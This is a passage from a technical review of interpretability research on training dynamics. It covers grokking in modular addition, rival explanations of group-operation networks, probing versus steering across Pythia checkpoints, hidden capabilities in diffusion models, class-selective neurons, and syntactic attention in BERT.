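The general circuit's gradual growth is compatible with the sudden rise in test accuracy. On an unseen question, the general circuit raises the score of the correct answer, while the memorised material adds arbitrary amounts to the scores of all the answers. The network is right only if the general circuit outweighs this interference.

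Suppose the general circuit gives the correct answer a lead that grows by one unit every 1,000 steps, and the interference gives some wrong answer a lead of between 8 and 12 units, depending on the question. Accuracy stays at zero for 8,000 steps and then climbs to 100 percent over the next 4,000. If the interference also shrinks by one unit every 1,000 steps from step 8,000 onward, the climb takes only 2,000 steps.

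The actual network fits this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the network's accuracy improved before its ordinary test accuracy did. It could in effect already generalise, but the memorised material obscured the answer.

All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the jump, because test loss, which has no threshold, also dropped suddenly. The speed of cleanup explains the rest. Once the general circuit could handle the training questions with smaller weights, weight decay removed the memorised solution. During this phase the total size of the weights fell sharply, and the embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input numbers) quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies. Whether the internal change looks gradual or abrupt therefore depends on the measure. Restricted loss declined over thousands of steps, while the embeddings became concentrated at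 about the same time as test accuracy rose.

Two features of the progress measures limit what this agreement shows. First, both losses are calculated from the network's outputs, and only the choice of frequencies comes from its weights. The losses are therefore not fully independent of test loss, and the size of the weights and the structure of the embeddings are better evidence of internal change. Second, the team took the frequencies from the finished network. They suggest reducing this hindsight by calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value. This gave broadly similar curves, but it still requires knowing that the network will use waves.

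Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will occur. Restricted loss shows that something is developing, but it has no known value at which test accuracy must rise.

### Predictions from circuit efficiency

A stronger test is to predict behaviour that nobody has seen. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, did this with a theory that treats grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, since it can reach the same low loss with smaller weights.

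On this theory, grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, whose strengths were set by training. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, when both conditions held. It never fell if the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell immediately if both tables were learned at the same speed.

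The new predictions depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a generalising circuit needs the same weight for any number of examples. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising needs 0.4 units of weight per example and generalising needs 600 units in total. The two are equal at 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size. With 3,830 examples, memorising needs 1,532 units, so training favours the generalising circuit. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs 400 units, so training favours the memorising circuit.

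Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers with the same modulus of 113. They first measured efficiency directly. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach a given logit, while networks whose logits came almost entirely from the general algorithm did not. The results varied considerably between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

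The most surprising prediction was that a network could lose its ability to generalise. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, and test accuracy should collapse. The team trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training them on small subsets. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, which the team calls ungrokking.

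The later training used only a subset of the original examples, so the network did not lose the skill by training on new material, as networks often do. The theory also implied that the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because changing that strength affects the penalty on both circuits alike. The curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. Ungrokking also occurred on other tasks.

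The evidence for the remaining prediction, semi-grokking, is weaker. Near the critical size the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them and middling test accuracy. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least 6 clearly ended this way. Many others paused at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not imply it, since training could also have left a network with only one circuit.

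In these experiments, unlike most work in this area, the predictions came before the observations. However, the results support a general claim about two circuits that differ in efficiency. Any general algorithm that is more efficient than memorising a large dataset would produce ungrokking, whether or not it used sines and cosines. The result is therefore good evidence that circuits compete, but little evidence about which algorithm the network learned.

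Varma and colleagues regard their explanation as incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay is reduced.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and found variations of the same algorithm in every one that generalised. A small change of architecture produces a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, using a modulus of 59. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

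The standard transformer used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It multiplies values derived from a and b, which attention makes easy. The constant-attention network instead took the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line. This requires absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines resemble pizza slices.

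The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The additional factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all equal 2. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 0.87, 0.5 and 0. Because 10 and 4 are opposite, their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, since the pairs that are nearly opposite differ from circle to circle. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, it answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly.

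The full set of logits can distinguish these two networks, but an accuracy curve cannot. In the constant-attention network, the logit of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula would have seemed to fit well.

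The difference also affects the progress measures. The Pizza's additional factor averages about 0.64 over all pairs. This constant part produces waves of the kind that restricted loss keeps, while the rest of the factor produces other waves. By the formula, about a fifth of the variance in a Pizza network's scores would fall outside K, so restricted loss would discard part of the general solution and excluded loss would count that part as memorisation.

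Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two.

Many other networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 percent had circular embeddings by a strict criterion. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. The networks covered a deliberately wide range of attention strengths, so these figures are not estimates of how often ordinary transformers depart from the Clock. Still, networks can reach perfect accuracy on a very simple task with algorithms nobody has yet described.

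### Rival explanations of group operations

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. Another dispute, about what a single kind of network is doing, began when researchers extended the work on modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. The most studied example here is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

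Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks turn each element a into a matrix M(a), chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. The network computes M(a)M(b) = M(ab) and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(ab)M(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

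In the main S₅ network, two families of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. One family became visible in the logits around step 250 and the other only around step 50,000. Other runs learned different families in a different order, so the order in one run would not predict that in another.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, offers another interpretation of the same kind of network. A coset is a set of elements related by the group's structure, such as all rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. Stander and colleagues observed that each hidden unit's input weights are nearly constant on cosets. The unit is inactive when the answer belongs to a particular coset; otherwise it activates and raises the network's confidence that the answer is outside that coset. Many units together narrow the possibilities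 down to one element.

Both teams supported their interpretations by intervening on the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not use cosets, and got results in the same direction as the original ones. Such interventions can refute an explanation but only weakly support one.

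### Explanations that guarantee accuracy

Wu and colleagues propose a harder test, following work by Gross and colleagues. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to use their explanation of it to prove that the network is accurate, and the proof should take less computation than running the network on every input.

The proof comes from a program that takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, the program calculates how far the correct answer leads every other answer in the idealised network, and bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is greater than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The real network's accuracy is therefore at least the share of inputs that pass this test. A false explanation cannot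 push this minimum above the true accuracy, because the program checks the explanation against the actual weights.

The team trained 100 networks on S₅, which has 14,400 possible inputs. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network. The matrix explanation gave no useful guarantee either, because Chughtai and colleagues had not specified how the hidden units carry out the multiplication.

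Wu and colleagues then found a structure that explains both earlier observations. In the most common case, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every rearrangement in S₅ permutes these vectors. Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of them. An idealised network with this structure treats all inputs alike, so the program can verify it with one calculation instead of 14,400.

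This explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as testing every input. It also explained why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices far more often than another of the same size. The common family needs 25 hidden units, while the rare one needs 100.

The guarantee was zero for about half the networks, although they were as accurate on the task as the rest. Inspection showed that many of these networks lacked part of the proposed structure, so the explanation did not fully fit them. Neither their accuracy nor the earlier tests would have revealed this, since all 100 networks had the properties that both previous teams described.

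A high guarantee is the closest form of agreement between the two analyses, because the behaviour follows logically from the mechanism. A low guarantee is less informative, because Wu and colleagues had to turn the coset explanation into a program themselves and concede that they may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary.

The test was applied only to finished networks. Running it at every checkpoint would give a curve of guaranteed accuracy to compare with the measured one. Leftover memorisation makes the real network differ from the ideal, so the guaranteed accuracy would probably stay at zero until cleanup was well advanced, even if the general circuit had formed much earlier.

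### From small networks to large ones

More recent work has extended these results to other architectures and to the theory of learning, mostly on the same few tasks. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that grokking soon appeared in other deep networks, though some researchers had suspected it was peculiar to transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and a periodic algorithm in diffusion models, which many image generators use.

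Theorists have also studied why training finds circular solutions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find an algorithm just because the network can represent it, and looks to statistics of the training data to explain why it finds these solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) claims to explain the whole process, from how individual units align with a frequency and compete to how the network eventually generalises. Such a theory could in principle allow researchers to derive the progress measure before training begins instead of relying on hindsight.

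Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. This was possible partly because researchers already knew the mathematics of modular addition, one circuit accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour, and they could test every input. Large language models do not meet these conditions. Even with these advantages, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual analysis, and their measures apply only to this task.

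The theory of circuit efficiency has a similar difficulty. It predicts a sharp transition because modular addition has one efficient general solution, one inefficient memorised solution and nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, which would not all improve performance at the same time.

The long delay before generalisation may also be less common in language models. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict repeated sequences, a task that induction heads solve. When the model was trained on new sequences at every step, training and test loss fell together in one sharp drop as the induction heads formed. When it was trained repeatedly on the same 512 examples, it memorised them first and generalised later. Pretraining on a large body of text is closer to the first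 case, so memorised answers are less likely to mask a circuit that forms there, and the circuit's effect on the outputs should appear sooner.

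## Information that is present before the model uses it

In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, the general algorithm grew for thousands of training steps while test accuracy stayed low. Researchers often report a simpler version of this gap in other models, where a probe can read information from the activations well before the model's answers reflect it. The model may have information that it does not yet use, but the gap can also come from the probe, the prompt or the choice of test questions.

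### Three measurements at each checkpoint

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know at each checkpoint whether a probe can read the information, whether the outputs express it, and whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the outputs. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured all three in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author.

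Xun evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The measure of the outputs starts from the answer margin:

s(x) = z(t\*, x) − max z(t, x), over all t ≠ t\*

Here z(t, x) is the logit of token t after prompt x, and t\* is the designated answer. If the answer has a logit of 5.0 and the closest competing token has 4.2, the margin is 0.8. Xun again used AUROC to measure how well this margin separates positive from negative examples, so both readability scores are on the same scale.

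For steering, Xun added the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, to the activations a at the layer where the probe had been trained:

a ← a + λŵ

e(λ) = average of [s(x with the edit) − s(x without it)]

Any push can disturb the output a little, so the effect needs a baseline. Xun made edits of the same size in random directions and calculated

z = (e − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random edits' effects. Suppose steering raises the margin by 0.010, while random edits raise it by 0.002 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005. Then z is 1.6. Xun counted anything between −2 and 2 as indistinguishable from random.

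### Readable from step 1,000

Xun tested eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of tasks. One required only a contrast between answer formats. The others added distracting cues, an answer the model already favoured, or interference from a related but wrong pattern.

Probes scored at least 0.99 on the development examples in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The same information appeared in the outputs much later, as the results for two of the models show.

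| Step | 2.8B: outputs (AUROC) | 2.8B: steering (z) | 12B: outputs (AUROC) | 12B: steering (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | −2.68 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | −2.48 | 0.51 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.62 | −0.91 | 0.56 | 2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.91 | −0.56 |

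Across all six models, steering was indistinguishable from random in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It helped in only one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. In the other four it moved the margin the wrong way, always at step 1,000 or 2,000. With 48 tests, about two would fall outside the range by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence that steering helps. The early negative results are harder to attribute to chance, because all twelve z values from the first two checkpoints were below zero.

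The gap between probes and outputs is large, but the study has no untrained baseline. The probe score was near its ceiling by the first checkpoint, so training may account for little of it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) includes an untrained baseline. The researchers injected content into the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model, and a probe identified that content 18.3 percent of the time at step 0 and 76.9 percent of the time after 8.4 billion tokens of training. Most of the later score therefore depended on training.

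Xun found that representations became readable early, but did not find a later point at which steering began to work, because no model had a steering effect outside the random range at the final checkpoint. The experiment therefore does not establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that representations "become readable before they become causal". Xun also reports that readability came first in 11 of 11 cases, but those cases were selected because their milestones occurred in that order.

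Xun preregistered two hypotheses, and the tests of both were inconclusive. The first was that the onset of controllability would shift with model size. The estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second was that the onset would change consistently over training. The test reached one verdict for three models and none for three, so there was no majority. About 35 percent of the individual series moved backwards over training by the registered measure. Xun's explanation is that readability, output and steering develop at different speeds, so no single onset could describe them. This fits the data, but the registered tests did not examine it.

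A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 found smaller effects in the same direction. Under a rule set beforehand, a replication on fewer than three model sizes could count as "weak" at most.

Xun also found a fault that could affect other work on Pythia. A widely copied version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model contained identical weights under different step numbers. Xun discovered this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weight files before using any checkpoint, and switched to an intact version. Community members separately reported the same fault in steps 0 to 6,300. With the faulty copy, internal and behavioural curves would both appear flat over those steps, and a researcher could mistake the copying error for agreement.

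### What a failed edit can show

Xun's steering test is too narrow to show that the models had the information but did not use it, because the best direction for reading a variable may be a poor direction for changing it.

Suppose two of the numbers in a model's activations are a₁ = v + n and a₂ = n, where v is the information of interest, either 1 or −1, and n is unrelated variation. The best probe computes a₁ − a₂, which equals v exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose later layers compute a₁ + a₂, which equals v + 2n, so the output depends on v. Adding the probe's direction (1, −1) to the activations doesn't change this sum, so the edit fails. Adding (1, 0), the direction in which the two classes differ on average, raises the sum by 1.

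Real models show the same separation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions. At one end was a direction adjusted for the correlations among activations, as in this example, and at the other was the difference between class averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probing direction differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between averages.

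The size of the edit matters too. Xun measured the normal size of the activations along the probe's direction. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this size rose from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of length 1 was about 26 times the normal size at first and less than half of it by the end. The early edits may have pushed the model into states it does not normally reach, which could explain why they made answers worse. Xun reports that the results were flat at every strength tested, but does not list the strengths. The results would also be flat if the direction were wrong, as in the example above.

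The experiment may have been too insensitive to detect a steering effect in the two largest models. The largest steering effect in any model was 0.016, while a typical random edit changed the margin by 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and by 0.033 in the largest. Under Xun's own rule, an effect smaller than that of a typical random edit is unresolved.

Xun argues that the unused information grows during training, because the steering effect becomes tiny relative to the normal size of the activations along the probe's direction. But the effect is near zero and that size grows up to 57-fold, so the ratio would shrink even if the model's use of the information did not change.

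An edit can also have little effect at a site that does influence the model's answers. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) first verified that a particular site in a network affected its answers on a synthetic causal-reasoning task. Stronger edits along a linear direction at that site had larger effects, but none was large enough to meet the study's criterion.

Xun acknowledges that a null result does not mean steering is impossible, but defends the method as a simple test that is the same at every model size and checkpoint. The null result does show that a good probe is not always a good way to control the model. Activation patching would be a better test of whether the model uses the information, because it does not rely on the probe's direction. If patching had no effect, though, another layer or position could still carry a copy of the information.

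### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A successful intervention is easier to interpret because it produces the behaviour itself. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) intervened on small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The prompts were numbers giving the colour and size, and a separate classifier judged the images.

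At first, the models responded to the new request with something close to a combination they had seen in training. Partway through training, the average output turned sharply towards small blue circles. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100 percent accuracy at about step 8,000, while others never did.

The team also tried two other ways to elicit the ability. In overprompting, they asked for a more intense blue than the model had been trained on. In the appendix's example, training used red, green and blue values around (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and the strongest prompt used (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). In the other method, they edited the model's internal representation of the prompt, h:

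h′ = h + αh(blue) − βh(large)

This strengthens the part of h that corresponds to blue and weakens the part that corresponds to large. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, including runs in which ordinary prompts never succeeded.

Neither method could have supplied the whole ability, because both failed at earlier checkpoints. But the team tried several strengths of each and reported the best result for overprompting. This gave overprompting more chances to succeed than an ordinary prompt, so the gap of about 2,000 steps may be somewhat overstated.

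To find out what was still missing at step 6,000, the team took the component that converts the prompt into h from the final checkpoint and inserted it into earlier ones. In some runs, ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. This suggests that the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles and that the delay came from converting the prompt. In other runs the replacement did not help, so this explanation does not cover every case.

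The team found a similar gap in a model trained on photographs of celebrities. The photographs showed men with and without hats, but women only without hats. Ordinary prompts did not produce women with hats within two million steps, while edits to the model's internal representation began to produce them at around step 500,000. The gap also appeared on another task with coloured shapes, after the team removed the colour from half of the prompts for one type of shape. Overprompting reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but three of five runs still failed with ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps.

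Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, where circuits form gradually, because they believe the ability emerges suddenly even inside the model. The evidence for suddenness is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because their accuracy score counts an image as correct only if both its colour and size are right.

### Which behavioural onset to compare

Overprompting changes only the model's input, so it is a behavioural test. A researcher could have used it to find the ability at step 6,000 without examining the network's internals. In this case, much of the apparent disagreement between internal and behavioural evidence was a difference between the results of two kinds of prompt.

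The step at which a behaviour first appears can depend on how the model is prompted, so a reported onset needs to include the method used to elicit the behaviour. Suppose an internal measure changes at step 6,000. With ordinary prompts, the behaviour appears at step 8,000 in some runs and not at all in others. With overprompting, it appears no later than the internal change.

Both dates are useful, because the ordinary-prompt date marks when the ability would appear in normal use and the earlier date marks when the model could be made to show it. To compare them fairly, researchers have to try the same set of prompts at every checkpoint and choose the best one using different examples from those used for the final score. In language models, they could vary the wording or add worked examples. The resulting date is only an upper limit, because a better prompt might reveal the ability at an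 earlier checkpoint.

### When the test questions change with the model

Some studies look for information that a model does not yet use by probing only questions it still gets wrong. In the unreviewed, single-author preprint *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) found that this makes the information hard to follow through training.

Lam-Muir trained small transformers (30 million parameters) to follow chains of relations in an artificial world. A two-step question might ask who teaches Ana's brother. Training moved on to longer chains once accuracy on unseen questions passed 95 percent. One model received the questions as symbols and another as English-like sentences.

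The symbol model took 70 epochs, or passes through the training data, to master three-step questions, and the sentence model took 13,055. The sentence model then mastered four-step questions in eight more epochs. During the three-step stage, it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-step test questions correctly, and it ended with none correct. It may have been developing something useful for four-step questions all along, but these scores cannot show whether it was.

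Lam-Muir trained probes to predict the correct answer, out of 40 possibilities, from the activations just before the model answered. The test included only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly.

| Source of prediction | Sentence model | Symbol model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Frequency of each answer | 4.8% | 4.6% |
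| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The symbol model has a small but clear signal. The sentence model's score is only 0.8 percentage points above the score from guessing based on answer frequency. Lam-Muir reports a p-value of 0.013 for the sentence model, but that compares its score with shuffled data, which averaged 2.9 percent, not with the frequency baseline. Successes were uneven in both models, with correct predictions for only 16 of the 40 answers in the sentence model and 21 in the symbol model.

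It is hard to tell whether the signal grew by repeating the probe at successive checkpoints, because the test excluded each question once the model answered it correctly. The set of questions therefore changed as the model improved.

Scoring a probe only on questions the model cannot yet answer can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose the model at first cannot answer 50 easy questions, on which the probe scores 30 percent, or 50 hard ones, on which it scores 5 percent. The probe's average is 17.5 percent. Later the model answers all the easy questions, and the probe's score on the hard ones rises to 10 percent. The average over the remaining questions has fallen from 17.5 to 10 percent, although the information for the hard questions became easier to read.

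Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that remained unanswered over several checkpoints and included at least two for each of the 40 answers. No such set existed, even for two consecutive checkpoints. Only about 55 percent of the eligible questions stayed eligible from one checkpoint to the next. Lam-Muir rejected fixes such as smoothing the curve or relaxing the requirements, and classed the result as "not cleanly evaluable". The result is therefore not evidence that the information failed to develop.

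A larger test might avoid the problem. Researchers could group questions by the point in training at which the model first answers them correctly, then follow each group up to that point. Each group would need enough questions with each possible answer. Probing all questions throughout training would also keep the set fixed, but it would mix information present before the model answers correctly with information present when it does.

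### Structure that remains after its use declines

A network can also retain internal structure that it no longer needs. In image classifiers, some neurons respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Researchers measure this by the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and μ₂ is its average activation for all other classes. Averages of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class has an index of 1.

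Ablation alone cannot establish whether a network needs its class-selective neurons, even though they seem to explain how it recognises classes. Removing one may have no effect if other neurons do the same job. Even when removal does cause damage, the network may have come to depend on a neuron that it could have learned to do without.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. In a ResNet18, a common type of image classifier, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Accuracy dropped below its original level only when they reduced selectivity below 0.12. When they rewarded selectivity instead, the network performed worse.

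The network's selectivity might have shifted into combinations of neurons, where the penalty would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these had become less selective too. So high selectivity in individual neurons was not necessary for good performance.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks develop these neurons. In a larger classifier, ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell in the early and middle layers over the next few epochs, though not to zero. In most of those layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. But removing random neurons always did more damage than removing selective ones.

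The team then applied a strong penalty starting at different epochs. Accuracy was lower throughout training if the penalty began at epoch 0, but barely changed if it began anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 5. They conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are mostly left over from a brief period when they were useful. Biderman and colleagues likewise describe them as a vestige of early training.

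There is good evidence that the finished network does not need class-selective neurons, but weaker evidence that early training does. A mild penalty on selectivity from epoch 0 did no harm, which fits the earlier results from Leavitt and Morcos. The strong penalty may have disrupted an unstable early network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues found that penalising and rewarding selectivity both made the network overpredict certain classes in the first few epochs. When they removed the penalty after those epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property, only in the first epoch, would help to separate the effect of losing selectivity from that of general disruption.

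## New training runs as a test of the link

Ranadive and colleagues retrained an image classifier several times, starting a penalty on class selectivity at a different epoch each time, to find out when the classifier needs class-selective neurons. They could not have found this out by watching the original run, because in any one run a structure forms once and an ability appears once. If the structure forms first, it may have produced the ability, an earlier change may have produced both, or the structure may be a by-product of learning with no use of its own.

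Ablating the structure at successive checkpoints shows whether the network needs it at each one, but not whether the network needed it to learn.

New training runs can show what a network needed in order to learn a behaviour. Researchers can suppress the mechanism, speed up its development or hold it fixed during training, then check whether the behaviour also changes. They can also repeat the run with other seeds or data and check whether networks that differ internally also behave differently.

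### Syntax in BERT's attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues altered the training of BERT, a masked language model. During training, about 15 percent of the tokens are hidden, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides.

In "She fed hungry cats", "hungry" depends grammatically on "cats", and "cats" depends on "fed". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one type of dependency, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues studied this specialisation, which they call syntactic attention structure.

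To measure it, they treated each attention head as a simple parser. For each word, the head's prediction of what it depends on is the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. They chose the most accurate head for each type of relation and calculated the share of words for which the prediction was right. This share, the unlabelled attachment score, describes the model's internals but does not show that the model uses the structure.

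The test of grammatical ability was BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts the acceptable sentence "These patients do respect themselves" with "These patients do respect himself". A sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its tokens when each is hidden in turn. The model is right if the acceptable sentence scores higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

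The team dated the onset of each measure f by finding the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. If a score is 0.50 at step 15,000, 0.51 at step 20,000 and 0.60 at step 25,000, it rises by 0.01 and then by 0.09, so the second difference at step 20,000 is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08.

In all three ordinary runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP onset came later in the same drop. This order is consistent with grammar depending on the attention structure, but also with the structure simply being easier to learn.

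Across 25 finished BERT models from an earlier public release, which differed only in their random seeds, the attachment score did not correlate with either BLiMP accuracy or loss. This seemed to count against the idea. However, if grammatical ability requires only a certain amount of the structure and all 25 models had enough, further differences would not matter.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

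The team next added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss, and the sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser marked as dependent. γ(i, j) is the strongest attention from word i to word j in any head, plus the strongest from j to i. Training penalises attention between dependent words if λ is positive and rewards it if λ is negative.

The table shows averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which each model receives some further training. All columns except the last are for step 100,000.

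| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the attachment score nor BLiMP accuracy had a clear onset, and the models ended up worse at grammar. This result is much better evidence of a causal link than the order of the two onsets in ordinary runs.

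Suppression seems to have done something more specific than make the models worse in general. The penalty also raised the loss, which might by itself explain their lower BLiMP accuracy. But the promoted models had even higher loss and lower GLUE scores, and their BLiMP accuracy still matched that of ordinary models.

The results support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. Models with little of the structure still had an accuracy of 0.67 or 0.62 on the pairs, well above chance. The team concedes that these models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the necessary information. Promoting the structure did not clearly improve grammatical ability either. In models where it was promoted, the BLiMP onset came before the attachment score had levelled off, and the team suggests that the structure only has to reach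 some threshold. That would also explain why the 25 finished models showed no correlation.

### Brief early suppression

When syntactic attention was permanently suppressed, the loss began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, and these models briefly outperformed the others. The team infers that a different strategy competes with syntactic attention. What that strategy is remains uncertain, but the suppressed models improved at predicting hidden words within long stretches of text before they improved within short ones, and they attended less to neighbouring words. Both findings suggest that the models relied more on distant context than on local syntax.

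If early syntactic attention crowds out something useful, delaying it might help. The team therefore suppressed it by setting λ to 0.001 at the start of training, then set λ to zero after a chosen number of steps. Models whose suppression ended at step 3,000 had a slightly lower loss at step 100,000 than ordinary models, 1.75 against 1.77. That comparison favours them, because the team chose step 3,000 from several options for giving the lowest loss at step 100,000. By step 300,000 both kinds of model had a loss of 1.55. Brief suppression therefore seems to speed up training a little without producing a better final model.

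The release times are more informative about the link between structure and grammar. After brief suppression, the jump in the attachment score came sooner and was larger than usual. With longer suppression, the jump came later and was smaller, until it disappeared. Whenever the jump occurred, the BLiMP onset came after it. A fixed feature of the training schedule, such as the learning rate, could explain why the two onsets are close together in one run, but not why they move together across runs.

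### What else a penalty changes

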